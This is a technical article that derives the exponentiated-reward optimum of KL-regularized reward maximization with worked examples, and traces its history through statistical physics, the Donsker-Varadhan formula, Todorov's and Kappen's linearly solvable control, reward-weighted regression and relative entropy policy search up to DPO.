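# The closed-form optimum of KL-regularized reward maximization before DPO

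## The objective and its exact solution

KL-regularized reward maximization is the problem of finding a probability distribution over outputs that has a high average reward but stays close to a fixed starting distribution, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The problem has an exact closed-form solution, in which each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/constant), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

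Physicists have had a version of this formula since 1902, and statisticians since the 1950s at the latest. Researchers in optimal control, robotics and deep reinforcement learning later built training methods on it, and by 2022 it had appeared in papers on language models. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues solved the formula for the reward and put the result into a standard model of human preferences. This let them train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. Developers quickly adopted the method, known as DPO. Lambert's introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β (October 2023) and Llama 3 Instruct among the many models whose developers used DPO or a variant.

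That step takes only a logarithm and a rearrangement. Rafailov and colleagues did not present the formula itself as new. They called its derivation "straightforward" and cited four earlier papers for it, the oldest from 2007. The puzzle is why such a short step from a familiar formula appeared in print only in 2023.

### Policies, rewards and preferences

A policy is a probability distribution over actions or outputs, given a situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the output y is a complete answer, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model produces y given x. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most of the mathematics can treat each answer as a single item.

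The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that expresses how good y is as a response to x. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed distribution from which the new policy should not stray too far; in language work it is usually the model as it stood before reward training. The KL divergence measures the straying:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

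The KL divergence is the average log-ratio of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with the average taken under $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $\pi$ gives any probability to an output that has none under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Swapping the two distributions generally changes its value, so it is not a true distance.

For a prompt x, the KL-regularized objective is the expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence:

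$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The constant β, often called the temperature, is the extra average reward a policy needs to offset each additional unit of divergence. With many prompts, the objective is the average of $J$ over them.

The KL penalty always lowers the reward somewhat, but without it the best policy would put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). Korbak cites reports of the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. The penalty also helps when the reward comes from a trained model. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such a model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and the penalty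 keeps the policy close to such text.

In language work the reward usually does come from a trained model, because no one can write down a formula for a good answer. People can, however, say which of two answers they prefer. The usual bridge from such comparisons to a numerical reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It makes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ a function of the difference between their rewards:

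$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-unit difference raises that to 88 percent. Since only the difference matters, adding ten to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences. Comparisons can therefore determine the gaps between the rewards of a prompt's answers, but not their overall level.

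Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the recorded preferences most probable. They then train the policy on the KL-regularized objective, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) in most early systems. The exact solution applies to the second stage and holds for any reward, regardless of its origin.

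### Deriving the optimum

Suppose for now that the policy can be any probability distribution at all. The best distribution for one prompt then places no restriction on the best distribution for another, and it is enough to solve the problem for a single x. Writing out the divergence puts both terms of the objective under one sum. Turning the ratio upside down changes the sign of its logarithm, so the penalty can appear with a plus:

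$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \Big( r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} \Big)\, \pi(y|x).$$

Take out a factor of $-\beta$, which turns the ratio the right way up again:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right].$$

The reward term equals $\log \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}.$$

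The sum now looks almost like a KL divergence. What is missing is that the expression in the denominator does not add up to one over all outputs, so it is not yet a probability distribution. The repair is to divide it by its own total. That total is the partition function,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta),$$

and the division gives a proper distribution, the exponentiated-reward policy:

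$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

The old denominator is $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y|x)$. Substituting this, and remembering that the probabilities $\pi(y|x)$ add up to one, so that $\log Z(x)$ comes out of the sum unchanged, completes the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, so all that remains is to make the second as small as possible. Gibbs' inequality is the theorem that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. It follows from the fact that $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive t, with equality only at $t = 1$. Applied to $t = \pi^*/\pi$ and averaged under $\pi$, this gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) \le \sum_y \pi^*(y|x) - 1 = 0$. Hence $\pi^*$ is the one and only optimum, and the value of the objective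 there is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues give essentially this derivation in an appendix, and Lambert goes through it more slowly. Both drop the $\log Z(x)$ term because it cannot affect the choice of policy. Keeping it is useful, though, because the last identity then shows that any policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. A neural network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, and the identity then gives how far it falls short.

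### An example with three outputs

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, with reference policy probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and that β = 1. Multiplying each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. These add up to Z = 2.793. Dividing each by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

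The optimal policy raises the average reward from 0.7 under the reference policy to 1.350. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.323, so the objective is 1.350 − 0.323 = 1.027, which matches the logarithm of 2.793. The reference policy itself has no penalty and scores 0.7. Always producing the third output gives the maximum reward of 2, but the divergence from the reference is log 5 = 1.609, so at this temperature it scores only 0.391, which is worse than the reference policy.

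The reference policy falls short of the maximum by 0.327, which is its KL divergence from the optimum. The divergence in the opposite direction, from the optimum to the reference, was 0.323. These are different quantities that happen to be close here.

Changing β changes the optimum as follows.

| β | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average reward | KL from reference | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
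| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 |
| 0.1 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | > 0.999 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 |

When β is very large, $r/\beta$ is close to zero for every output, so its exponential is close to one and the optimal policy is nearly the reference policy. The maximum value then approaches the average reward under the reference policy, which is 0.7 in this case. A closer approximation adds the variance of the reward under the reference policy divided by 2β. At β = 10 this gives 0.7305, while the exact value is 0.7309.

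When β is very small, the exponential of the highest reward is much larger than all the others. The optimum then concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward, and if several tie, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. The maximum value approaches the highest reward from below. It is roughly that reward plus β times the logarithm of the reference probability of the best outputs, which at β = 0.1 is 2 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 1.839. *Message-Passing Algorithms and Homology* (2020) states the same two limits for the policy in a physics setting, where the reference distribution is uniform.

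The formula only reweights outputs that the reference policy can already produce. An output with zero probability under the reference policy has zero probability under the optimal policy for every β, because zero times any exponential is zero.

### The older mathematics

The terms "partition function" and "temperature" come from statistical physics, where the outputs are the states of a physical system, each with an energy $H$. At temperature $T$, the system's equilibrium distribution is proportional to $\exp(-H/kT)$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The Gibbs variational principle characterizes this distribution as the one with the lowest free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) trace the principle to Chapter XI of J. Willard Gibbs's 1902 book. Replacing energy with negative reward and $kT$ with β gives the reward problem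 with a uniform reference distribution, since the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy. Physicists usually write β for $1/kT$, the reciprocal of its meaning here. The principle also has a version with an arbitrary reference distribution, as in *A variational approach to sampling in diffusion processes* (2024), and that version is the KL-regularized problem with the sign reversed.

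Probability theorists know the result as the Donsker-Varadhan variational formula. For a reference distribution P and a function h,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{h}\big] = \sup_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[h] - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \Big\}.$$

Setting $h = r/\beta$ and multiplying both sides by β turns the left side into $\beta \log Z(x)$ and the right side into the maximum of the objective. Alquier (2021) proves the formula in two lines in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, using the same completed divergence as above. Alquier uses the formula to find the best way of randomizing over predictors when a bound on their error contains a KL term. The solution has the same form, with the exponential of a negative loss in place of the exponential of a reward.

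Sources credit the general case of the formula to different papers by Donsker and Varadhan. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, credit *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. III* (1976), while *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) credits a 1975 paper. For finite sets, Alquier credits Solomon Kullback, and Singh and colleagues cite Exercise 8.28 in Kullback's 1959 book. They add that Arnold Zellner rediscovered the formula in statistics in 1988.

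For language models, the finite case is enough, because answers of bounded length over a fixed vocabulary form a finite set. The optimum that DPO starts from had therefore been available as a textbook exercise for more than sixty years. The general theorem also requires Z to be finite and an integrability condition to ensure that some distribution attains the maximum. Both conditions hold automatically with finitely many outputs and finite rewards.

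### Why nobody can sum Z(x) for text

In the example above, computing Z took three multiplications and an addition. For a language model, the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different answers of exactly 100 tokens, and the reference policy and the reward model would each have to evaluate every one.

Z(x) is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference policy, but a modest sample can estimate it badly because rare outputs can dominate the average. Suppose that β = 0.1, that almost every answer has reward 0, and that a single answer with reference probability one in a million has reward 2. The ordinary answers contribute about 1 to Z, and the rare one contributes about 485. A sample of 10,000 answers will miss the rare one 99 times out of 100, giving an estimate of 1 when the true value is about 486. The error is smaller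 in milder cases, but Rafailov and colleagues still describe the partition function as "expensive to estimate" and give this as the reason the formula is hard to use in practice.

The formula gives the relative weight of any finished answer, but generating text from $\pi^*$ would still be hard even if Z(x) were known exactly. A language model generates one token at a time, and the probability of each token under $\pi^*$ depends on the rewards of all the answers that begin with the text so far followed by that token. Computing these probabilities exactly would require another enormous sum for every candidate token at each position.

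### Three uses of the formula

Researchers have nevertheless found at least three distinct ways to use the formula without computing Z(x).

One approach is to treat $\pi^*$ as a target to approximate. Since the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence from $\pi^*$, any algorithm that raises the objective also moves the policy toward $\pi^*$. RLHF with PPO does this. In the standard practice, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, the algorithm samples answers from the current policy and gives each the reward $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, which does not contain $Z(x)$. Korbak uses the same identity to interpret $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior.

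The formula can also supply training weights. One draws outputs from the reference policy, or from an earlier version of the policy in training, and fits the new policy to them by supervised learning, weighting each output in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the three-output example with β = 1, a thousand draws would contain about 500, 300 and 200 copies of the three outputs. Weighting turns these counts into 500, 815 and 1,478, which are in the same proportions as the optimum. Z is the same for all outputs of a prompt, so leaving it out does not change the proportions. This method, known as weighted regression, works poorly when β is small. At β = 0.1, one copy of the third output counts as much as 485 million copies of the first, so a handful of samples determine the fit. Two of the four papers that Rafailov and colleagues cite for the formula, by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal in 2007 and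 by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues in 2019, belong to this line of work.

The remaining use of the formula is to solve it for the reward. Approximating the target and weighting the samples both start from a known reward and look for a policy, whereas solving for the reward starts from a policy and a reference policy and finds a reward for which that policy would be optimal. DPO depends on this inversion, which lets a loss on human preferences apply directly to the policy.

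## Optimal control and robot policy search, up to 2010

Optimal control is the study of how to steer a system, such as a robot arm or an aircraft, at the lowest total cost. The exact solution above covers a single choice, but a controller makes many, and each action changes the situation it faces next. The solution extends to sequences of choices if the cost of steering is a KL divergence. Hilbert Kappen of Radboud University published a form of this result in 2005, and Emanuel Todorov of the University of California San Diego published another in 2006. Robot learning researchers arrived at similar exponential weights soon afterwards, at first without a KL penalty.

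### Linearly solvable control

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), considers a system that moves at random among a finite number of states. Without control, it moves from state i to state j with probability $p(j|i)$. The controller can replace these passive dynamics with any probabilities $p'(j|i)$ that keep impossible moves impossible. The cost of each step is $q(i)$ in state i, plus the KL divergence of the controlled probabilities from the passive ones. The process ends when it reaches a final state, where the cost is zero.

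Let $v(i)$ be the lowest expected total cost from state i onwards. The Bellman equation, the central equation of optimal control, expresses this value through the values of the possible next states:

$$v(i) = q(i) + \min_{p'} \Big[ \mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) + \sum_j p'(j|i)\, v(j) \Big].$$

The bracket is the KL-regularized objective with its sign reversed. The passive dynamics take the place of the reference policy, the reward for moving to j is $-v(j)$, and β = 1. The solution already derived therefore gives both the best probabilities and the minimum (Todorov obtained them with Lagrange multipliers):

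$$p^*(j|i) = \frac{p(j|i)\, e^{-v(j)}}{\sum_k p(k|i)\, e^{-v(k)}}, \qquad \min_{p'} [\,\cdot\,] = -\log \sum_k p(k|i)\, e^{-v(k)}.$$

Now put this minimum into the Bellman equation, change the sign of both sides and exponentiate. With $z(i) = e^{-v(i)}$, the result is

$$z(i) = e^{-q(i)} \sum_j p(j|i)\, z(j).$$

This Bellman equation is a set of linear equations in z, hence the name "linearly solvable", whereas most Bellman equations are nonlinear because they contain a minimum over actions. One can solve it by starting with every z equal to 1 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Todorov proved that this always converges, and in his simulations on random problems the number of iterations did not systematically grow with the number of states.

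A simple example has one ordinary state and one final state. Without control, the system stays in the ordinary state or moves to the final state with equal probability, and each step in the ordinary state costs 1. The final state has z = 1, so the ordinary state satisfies $z = e^{-1}(0.5z + 0.5)$, which gives z = 0.225 and v = 1.490. The optimal controller moves to the final state with probability 0.816. Leaving the system alone would have an expected cost of 2, because it would take two steps on average, and forcing the move every time would cost 1 + log 2 = 1.693.

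Todorov describes a control as a set of prices. Before each move the controller promises to pay $u_j = \log\big(p'(j|i)/p(j|i)\big)$ if the system goes to state j, and the average payment is the KL divergence. His formula for the best prices is

$$\log \frac{p^*(j|i)}{p(j|i)} = -v(j) - \log \sum_k p(k|i)\, e^{-v(k)}.$$

Moving the last term to the other side gives $-v(j)$ as the log-ratio of optimal to passive probabilities plus a log partition function. DPO relies on this same inversion, which here covers a single move with β = 1. Todorov points out that the last term is the same for every next state, the property that lets it cancel when next states are compared. But his 2006 paper assumes that the costs are known and uses the equation to find the controls. Later work on inverse methods for the same class of problems sought to infer the costs from observed behaviour.

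Text generation also fits this scheme. The states are unfinished answers, the passive dynamics are the reference model's next-token probabilities, and the only cost is $-r/\beta$ on a finished answer, which Todorov's fixed-horizon version allows. Then z for an unfinished answer is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's completions, and z for the bare prompt is Z(x). The equations remain linear, but there is one for every possible unfinished answer, so solving them is no easier than summing Z(x) directly.

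### What linearity bought

The linear equation led to new algorithms for problems of moderate size. To find the shortest path through a network, Todorov used a random walk as the passive dynamics and assigned a fixed cost ρ to each step before the destination. As ρ grows, the step costs outweigh the control costs, and v/ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. In a small grid with ρ = 50, the rounded answers matched the true lengths exactly. With ρ = 1, they were too large but almost perfectly proportional to the true lengths, with an R² of 0.997. If ρ is too high, however, a computer may be unable to distinguish $e^{-\rho}$ from zero.

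Todorov also approximated ordinary control problems, in which the controller chooses from a short list of actions. He did this by constructing a linearly solvable problem with matching costs and probabilities. On a grid world with random costs, the optimal values of the two problems had an R² of 0.986. He offered no theoretical guarantee for the approximation.

The equation for z also allows learning from experience without a model of the system. Its right-hand side is an average over passive moves, so each observed move from i to j gives an estimate of z(i), $e^{-q(i)}z(j)$, and the current value can be shifted toward it. Todorov called this Z-learning and compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates a separate cost for every action in every state. He built pairs of problems with identical solutions, tuned the learning rates separately and ran both algorithms under the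 same random policy. They learned equally fast on a small grid, and Z-learning was clearly faster on a larger one. Todorov notes that a less random policy would improve Q-learning, but could also improve Z-learning.

### Kappen's version, with noise as temperature

Kappen, in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), reached the linear equation from a different starting point. His system moves continuously and obeys

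$$dx = \big(b(x,t) + u\big)\,dt + d\xi,$$

where b is the drift, u is the control and $d\xi$ is random noise with covariance $\nu\,dt$. The controller pays $\tfrac{1}{2}u^{T}Ru$ per unit of time for its effort, a further cost V for the states it passes through, and an end cost φ. There is no KL divergence anywhere in the paper.

The Bellman equation for this problem is a partial differential equation for the optimal cost J. Minimizing over u leaves a term that is quadratic in the gradient of J. Kappen substituted $J = -\lambda \log \psi$. The second derivative of the logarithm produces another quadratic term, which cancels the first if $R\nu$ equals λ times the identity matrix. The remaining equation is linear in ψ. Kappen credits the logarithmic substitution to Erwin Schrödinger and its first use in control to Wendell Fleming in 1978. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic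 Optimal Control* (2025) traces the wider approach to a stochastic treatment of quantum mechanics that began in 1966.

Kappen's condition $R = \lambda\nu^{-1}$ makes his effort cost a KL penalty. Over a short time dt, the controlled and uncontrolled systems make Gaussian jumps with the same covariance, $\nu\,dt$, and means that differ by $u\,dt$. The KL divergence between these Gaussians is $\tfrac{1}{2}u^{T}\nu^{-1}u\,dt$. Multiplying it by λ gives $\tfrac{1}{2}u^{T}Ru\,dt$, which is exactly the effort cost. The constant λ is thus the temperature, and for a fixed R it rises with the noise. The condition also requires the effort cost to be high in directions with little noise and low in directions with a lot.

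Todorov (2009) links the discrete and continuous formulations through a derivation in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*. A theorem in *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* shows that minimizing the cost step by step is equivalent to choosing one distribution over whole trajectories that minimizes the average cost plus the KL divergence from the uncontrolled trajectories. This makes the connection with the single-choice problem clearer, since a trajectory can play the same role as a complete answer from a language model.

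The linear equation gives ψ as the average of $\exp(-\text{cost}/\lambda)$ over uncontrolled trajectories, where the cost leaves out control effort. To choose an action, Kappen simulates many such trajectories, weights each by this exponential, and averages their first random jolts, so the jolts that led to low-cost trajectories influence the control most. Weighted regression uses the same sampling idea, but Kappen computes an action directly instead of training a policy.

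The estimate can fail badly when rare outcomes supply most of the average, as they can for Z(x). In Kappen's test case, for example, a particle has to pass through one of two openings in a barrier halfway along its path, and most uncontrolled trajectories hit the barrier. Even with 100,000 simulated trajectories, the error in the estimated cost reached about 6 in places. Kappen then concentrated the simulation around the lowest-cost noise-free trajectories and corrected the weights accordingly, which reduced the maximum error to about 0.1 with only 100 trajectories for each starting position.

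In a second example, the two openings are equally far from the particle, one on each side. If noise has enough time to carry the particle toward either opening, the best controller steers between them. It commits to one only when the remaining time falls below a critical value, $1/\nu$ in Kappen's units. A controller that ignored the noise would commit from the start.

*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* credits Evangelos Theodorou and colleagues with bringing path integral control into robot learning in 2010. By then, other robotics researchers were already using exponential weights taken from separate work on learning from rewards.

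### Matching a policy to its rewards

Philip Sabes and Michael Jordan, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had turned rewards into probabilities a decade before Kappen. Sabes and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning by Probability Matching* (1995), defined a target distribution $\exp(r(x,y)/T)/Z_T(x)$ and trained a neural network to minimize its KL divergence from that target. This is the exponentiated-reward policy with a uniform reference and T in the place of β. Since $Z_T(x)$ does not depend on the network, they could drop it. Each sampled output then changes the network's parameters by an amount proportional to

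$$\big[\,r - T \log p_\theta(y|x)\,\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x).$$

The bracketed term is the modified reward that RLHF systems later optimized with PPO, except that it has no reference model. Sabes and Jordan remark that the log-probability "can be thought of as the network's estimate of the mean reward", which is already a way to recover a reward from a policy.

Sabes and Jordan tested probability matching on small networks made of several Gaussian "experts". One task was to learn the absolute value function with two experts, both of which are needed. Probability matching succeeded in all 50 trials, while REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient algorithm, succeeded in 48 percent. REINFORCE usually failed by settling on one expert before the other had explored the problem. In probability matching, the temperature kept both experts in use, and Sabes and Jordan recommended lowering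 it gradually as performance improved. They used the entropy term to encourage exploration and had no pretrained model to keep the policy close to.

Reward-weighted regression descends from the approach in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997). Dayan and Hinton studied a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989 and showed conditions under which it always raises the average reward, even when it makes large changes to the parameters. Gradient methods generally guarantee this only for small steps. They proved the result by treating the rule as a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure for fitting models with unobserved variables.

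### Reward-weighted regression

*Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) generalized this approach to robots with continuous movements. The EM argument treats rewards as an improper probability distribution, which need not sum to one, so the rewards must be positive. Peters and Schaal therefore replaced the reward r with a positive transformation u(r) that keeps the same ordering of actions.

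For a single state s, the transformed objective is the average of u under the policy $\pi_\theta$. Its logarithm has a lower bound for any distribution q over actions:

$$\log \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, u(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)\, u(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. EM raises the bound by alternating two steps. The first step fixes the policy and sets q to its optimum, which is proportional to $\pi_\theta(a|s)\,u(a)$ and makes the two sides equal. The second fixes q and maximizes $\sum_a q(a)\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ over the policy parameters. If the actions are sampled from the current policy, the second step amounts to supervised learning on those actions, with each weighted by its share of the total transformed reward.

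For a Gaussian policy whose mean is linear in some features of the state, the supervised step has an exact solution. Let Φ contain the features of the sampled states, Y the sampled actions and W the weights along its diagonal. The new parameters are

$$\theta = (\Phi^{T} W \Phi)^{-1} \Phi^{T} W Y,$$

which is ordinary weighted least squares. There is no gradient step and no step size to tune.

Peters and Schaal chose the transformation $u_\tau(r) = \tau e^{-\tau r}$. It decreases as r grows, so r must be a positive cost here. The algorithm also adjusts τ by the same EM argument, setting 1/τ to the weighted average cost. As the robot's costs fall, the weights become more selective. In a one-dimensional example, this adjustment made learning four times as fast.

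Rafailov and colleagues cite this paper for the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, but the paper has no KL penalty or fixed reference policy. Its stated goal is to maximize expected reward. The exponential is one convenient choice among the transformations that meet the paper's conditions.

A KL term is nevertheless implicit in the EM bound. Splitting the logarithm on the right-hand side gives

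$$\sum_a q(a)\log u(a) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

Setting $u = \exp(r/\beta)$ and multiplying both terms by β gives the KL-regularized objective for q, with the current policy as the reference. The first EM step therefore exactly solves the problem from which DPO is derived. The next round uses the newly fitted policy as its reference, whereas DPO keeps the reference fixed.

In the three-output example, suppose the policy can represent any distribution and u = exp(r). One round from the reference policy gives the optimum for β = 1. A second round multiplies by exp(r) again and gives the optimum for β = 0.5. Ten rounds give the optimum for β = 0.1, where the third output has almost all of the probability. The first round keeps the original penalty, and further rounds gradually remove it. The citation is accurate for the form of the update but not for the objective it solves.

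The robotics problem, operational space control, had little in common with language. It means directing a robot's hand in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates while the motors act on the joints. Many different motor commands can produce the same hand movement, and Peters and Schaal rewarded the ones that needed the least effort. Averaging successful commands can produce a physically invalid one, so they divided the robot's range of postures into small regions and fitted a linear controller in each.

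Peters and Schaal trained two simulated arms, starting with random movements to gather data. The three-joint arm learned for about two hours of real time and ended with motor commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. The seven-joint arm trained for about six hours and followed its target paths nearly as well, though its commands were further from optimal. They did not test the method on a physical robot, and they tested it only on problems with immediate rewards. Advantage-weighted regression, published in 2019, applied the idea to deep neural networks and delayed rewards.

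### Relative Entropy Policy Search

In the same year, Jan Peters also wrote a technical report, *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, 2007), whose abstract describes "a cute idea of how to create new policy search approaches". Peters, Mülling and Altun (2010) developed the idea fully in a conference paper of the same title. The method, relative entropy policy search (REPS), makes KL divergence an explicit part of the problem.

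Peters and colleagues designed relative entropy policy search (REPS) to keep a policy from changing so abruptly that it loses what it learned from earlier experience. A robot that always repeats the best action seen so far stops exploring and may settle on a poor solution. It may also avoid a good state because it has tried only bad actions there. Earlier methods, called natural policy gradients, limited each change with a local approximation to the KL divergence, which is accurate only for small steps. REPS uses the divergence itself and can take larger steps.

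Let $q(s,a)$ be the distribution of states and actions in the data collected so far, and let $p(s,a)$ be the distribution that the new policy would produce. REPS maximizes the average reward

$$\sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

subject to an upper limit ε on the information loss,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s,a} p(s,a) \log \frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} \le \varepsilon.$$

The new distribution must also add up to one and satisfy a flow constraint. In the long run a system must enter each state as often as it occupies it:

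$$\sum_{a} p(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\, P(s'|s,a) \quad \text{for every } s',$$

where $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action a leads from s to s'. Without this constraint the optimization could assign high probability to a rewarding state that no sequence of actions reaches so often. When there are too many states to treat separately, REPS requires the balance only for the averages of selected features.

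To solve a constrained problem, one can attach a multiplier to each constraint and add the results to the objective. Let η be the multiplier for the information bound, V(s) the multiplier for the flow into state s, and λ the multiplier for the total probability. Collecting terms gives the Lagrangian

$$L = \sum_{s,a} p(s,a)\Big[ \delta_V(s,a) - \eta \log \frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} - \lambda \Big] + \eta\varepsilon + \lambda,$$

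$$\delta_V(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s') - V(s).$$

The multiplier V acts as a value function, and $\delta_V$ is the Bellman error, the amount by which an action's reward and expected next value exceed the value of the present state. At the optimum the derivative of L with respect to each $p(s,a)$ is zero:

$$\delta_V(s,a) - \eta \log \frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)} - \eta - \lambda = 0.$$

The last two terms are the same for every state and action, so they affect only the normalization. Solving for p and taking the action probabilities in each state gives the new policy:

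$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{q(s,a)\, \exp(\delta_V(s,a)/\eta)}{\sum_b q(s,b)\, \exp(\delta_V(s,b)/\eta)}.$$

This is the exponentiated-reward policy with the observed data as its reference and the Bellman error as its reward. The multiplier η serves as the temperature, which the user does not choose. The user sets ε, and the algorithm works out the corresponding η by minimizing the dual function, obtained by putting the solution back into L:

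$$g(V,\eta) = \eta\varepsilon + \eta \log \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, \exp(\delta_V(s,a)/\eta).$$

The function's derivative with respect to η is $\varepsilon - \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, so at a minimum with positive η the KL divergence equals the bound ε. Setting the derivative with respect to the parameters of V to zero enforces the flow constraint. The function is convex, and Peters and colleagues minimize it with BFGS, a standard numerical optimizer. Their 2010 pseudocode has misplaced factors of η in both derivatives. A later copy of the paper, *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altun, 2012), corrects them.

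In practice the algorithm replaces the sums with averages over samples and repeats the update, each time taking the latest policy as the starting point. Peters and colleagues explain one such update by its effect on log-probabilities:

$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s) + \frac{\delta_V(s,a)}{\eta} - b(s).$$

The term b(s) is the logarithm of the partition function for state s. As with Todorov's costs, rearranging the policy formula would give $\delta_V = \eta \log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}) + \eta\, b(s)$. This inversion is unnecessary in REPS because the algorithm estimates $\delta_V$ from observed rewards before it calculates the new policy.

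### From a bound to a temperature

REPS limits the KL divergence, whereas the objective used for language models subtracts a penalty proportional to it. For a single decision, the two approaches have the same solutions. Suppose $\pi^*$ maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, and its divergence is ε. Any other policy with a divergence of at most ε has no larger a penalty. If it also had a higher expected reward than $\pi^*$, it would score higher on the penalized objective, which is impossible. So $\pi^*$ also maximizes expected reward among policies with a divergence of at most ε.

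In the three-output example, the optimum for β = 1 has a KL divergence of about 0.323 from the reference policy, which we use as the REPS bound. There is only one state, so the flow constraint has no effect and the dual depends only on η. The dual's values, each rounded separately, are as follows.

| η | ηε | η log Z | Dual g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 1.839 | 1.871 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 1.306 | 1.468 |
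| 1 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 1.350 |
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.861 | 1.507 |
| 10 | 3.228 | 0.731 | 3.959 |

The dual reaches its minimum at η = 1, where it equals 1.350, the average reward of the optimal policy. Loosening the bound to 0.915 would lower the temperature to 0.5. Once the bound reaches log 5 = 1.609, a policy that always produces the third output satisfies it, and the temperature falls to zero.

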